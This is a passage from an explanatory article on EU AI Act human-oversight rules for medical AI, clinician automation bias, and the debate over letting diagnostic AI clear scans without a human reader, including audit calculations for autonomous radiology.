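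These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law from July 2026, applies them from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category.

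Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to regulate them mainly under device law. ICTRecht's *MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act* explains that the Commission could then write the substance of Article 14 into the device rules instead.

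Awareness of the bias may not help much, since the 20-hour course seems to have achieved little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can't shorten a hospital's worklists, but Article 14 lets providers specify measures for the user's organisation to carry out, so a company could state how much checking time its accuracy claims are based on. A hospital that scheduled less time would then know it was using the system outside its tested conditions.

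### Letting the tool decide alone

If hurried people add little to a decision aid, some cases may not need a person to decide them. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans involved in these decisions may make care worse. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. Many practising physicians disagree.

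The experiments partly support this argument. In Rieger and Manzey's search task, people with an aid always did worse than the aid alone. As in the earlier example, a tired clinician who overrules 3% of correct advice can create more errors than they prevent. Autonomy also gives clinicians back more time than any other remedy described here. If an AI cleared 40 of a radiologist's 80 scans as normal and each would have taken two minutes, the radiologist would gain 80 minutes, or two more minutes for each remaining scan.

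A more cautious option has at least one person read every case. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms from programmes that normally use two readers. The AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, and a second person read the rest. This cut second readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. The approach depends on the first reader not seeing the AI's result. A hurried reader who copied the AI would agree with it, so the system would cancel the second reading in the cases that needed it.

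The strongest objection to full autonomy is that nobody is left to catch the AI's mistakes. A tired radiologist makes scattered errors, but a faulty software update could cause the same error in every hospital that installs it. Patients may also want a person to be responsible for a missed cancer, and radiologists who never see normal scans may become worse at recognising them. Managers could fill the time radiologists save with more scans.

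Regular audits would partly answer the first objection. If radiologists reread 1,500 randomly chosen scans that the AI had cleared and found no missed disease, the department could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 0.2%. At two minutes per scan, the rereading would take 50 hours, and the department would have to repeat it after every major software update. Radiologists would also need protected time for it, because they are less likely to find disease the AI missed if they are hurried and know that it cleared the scan.
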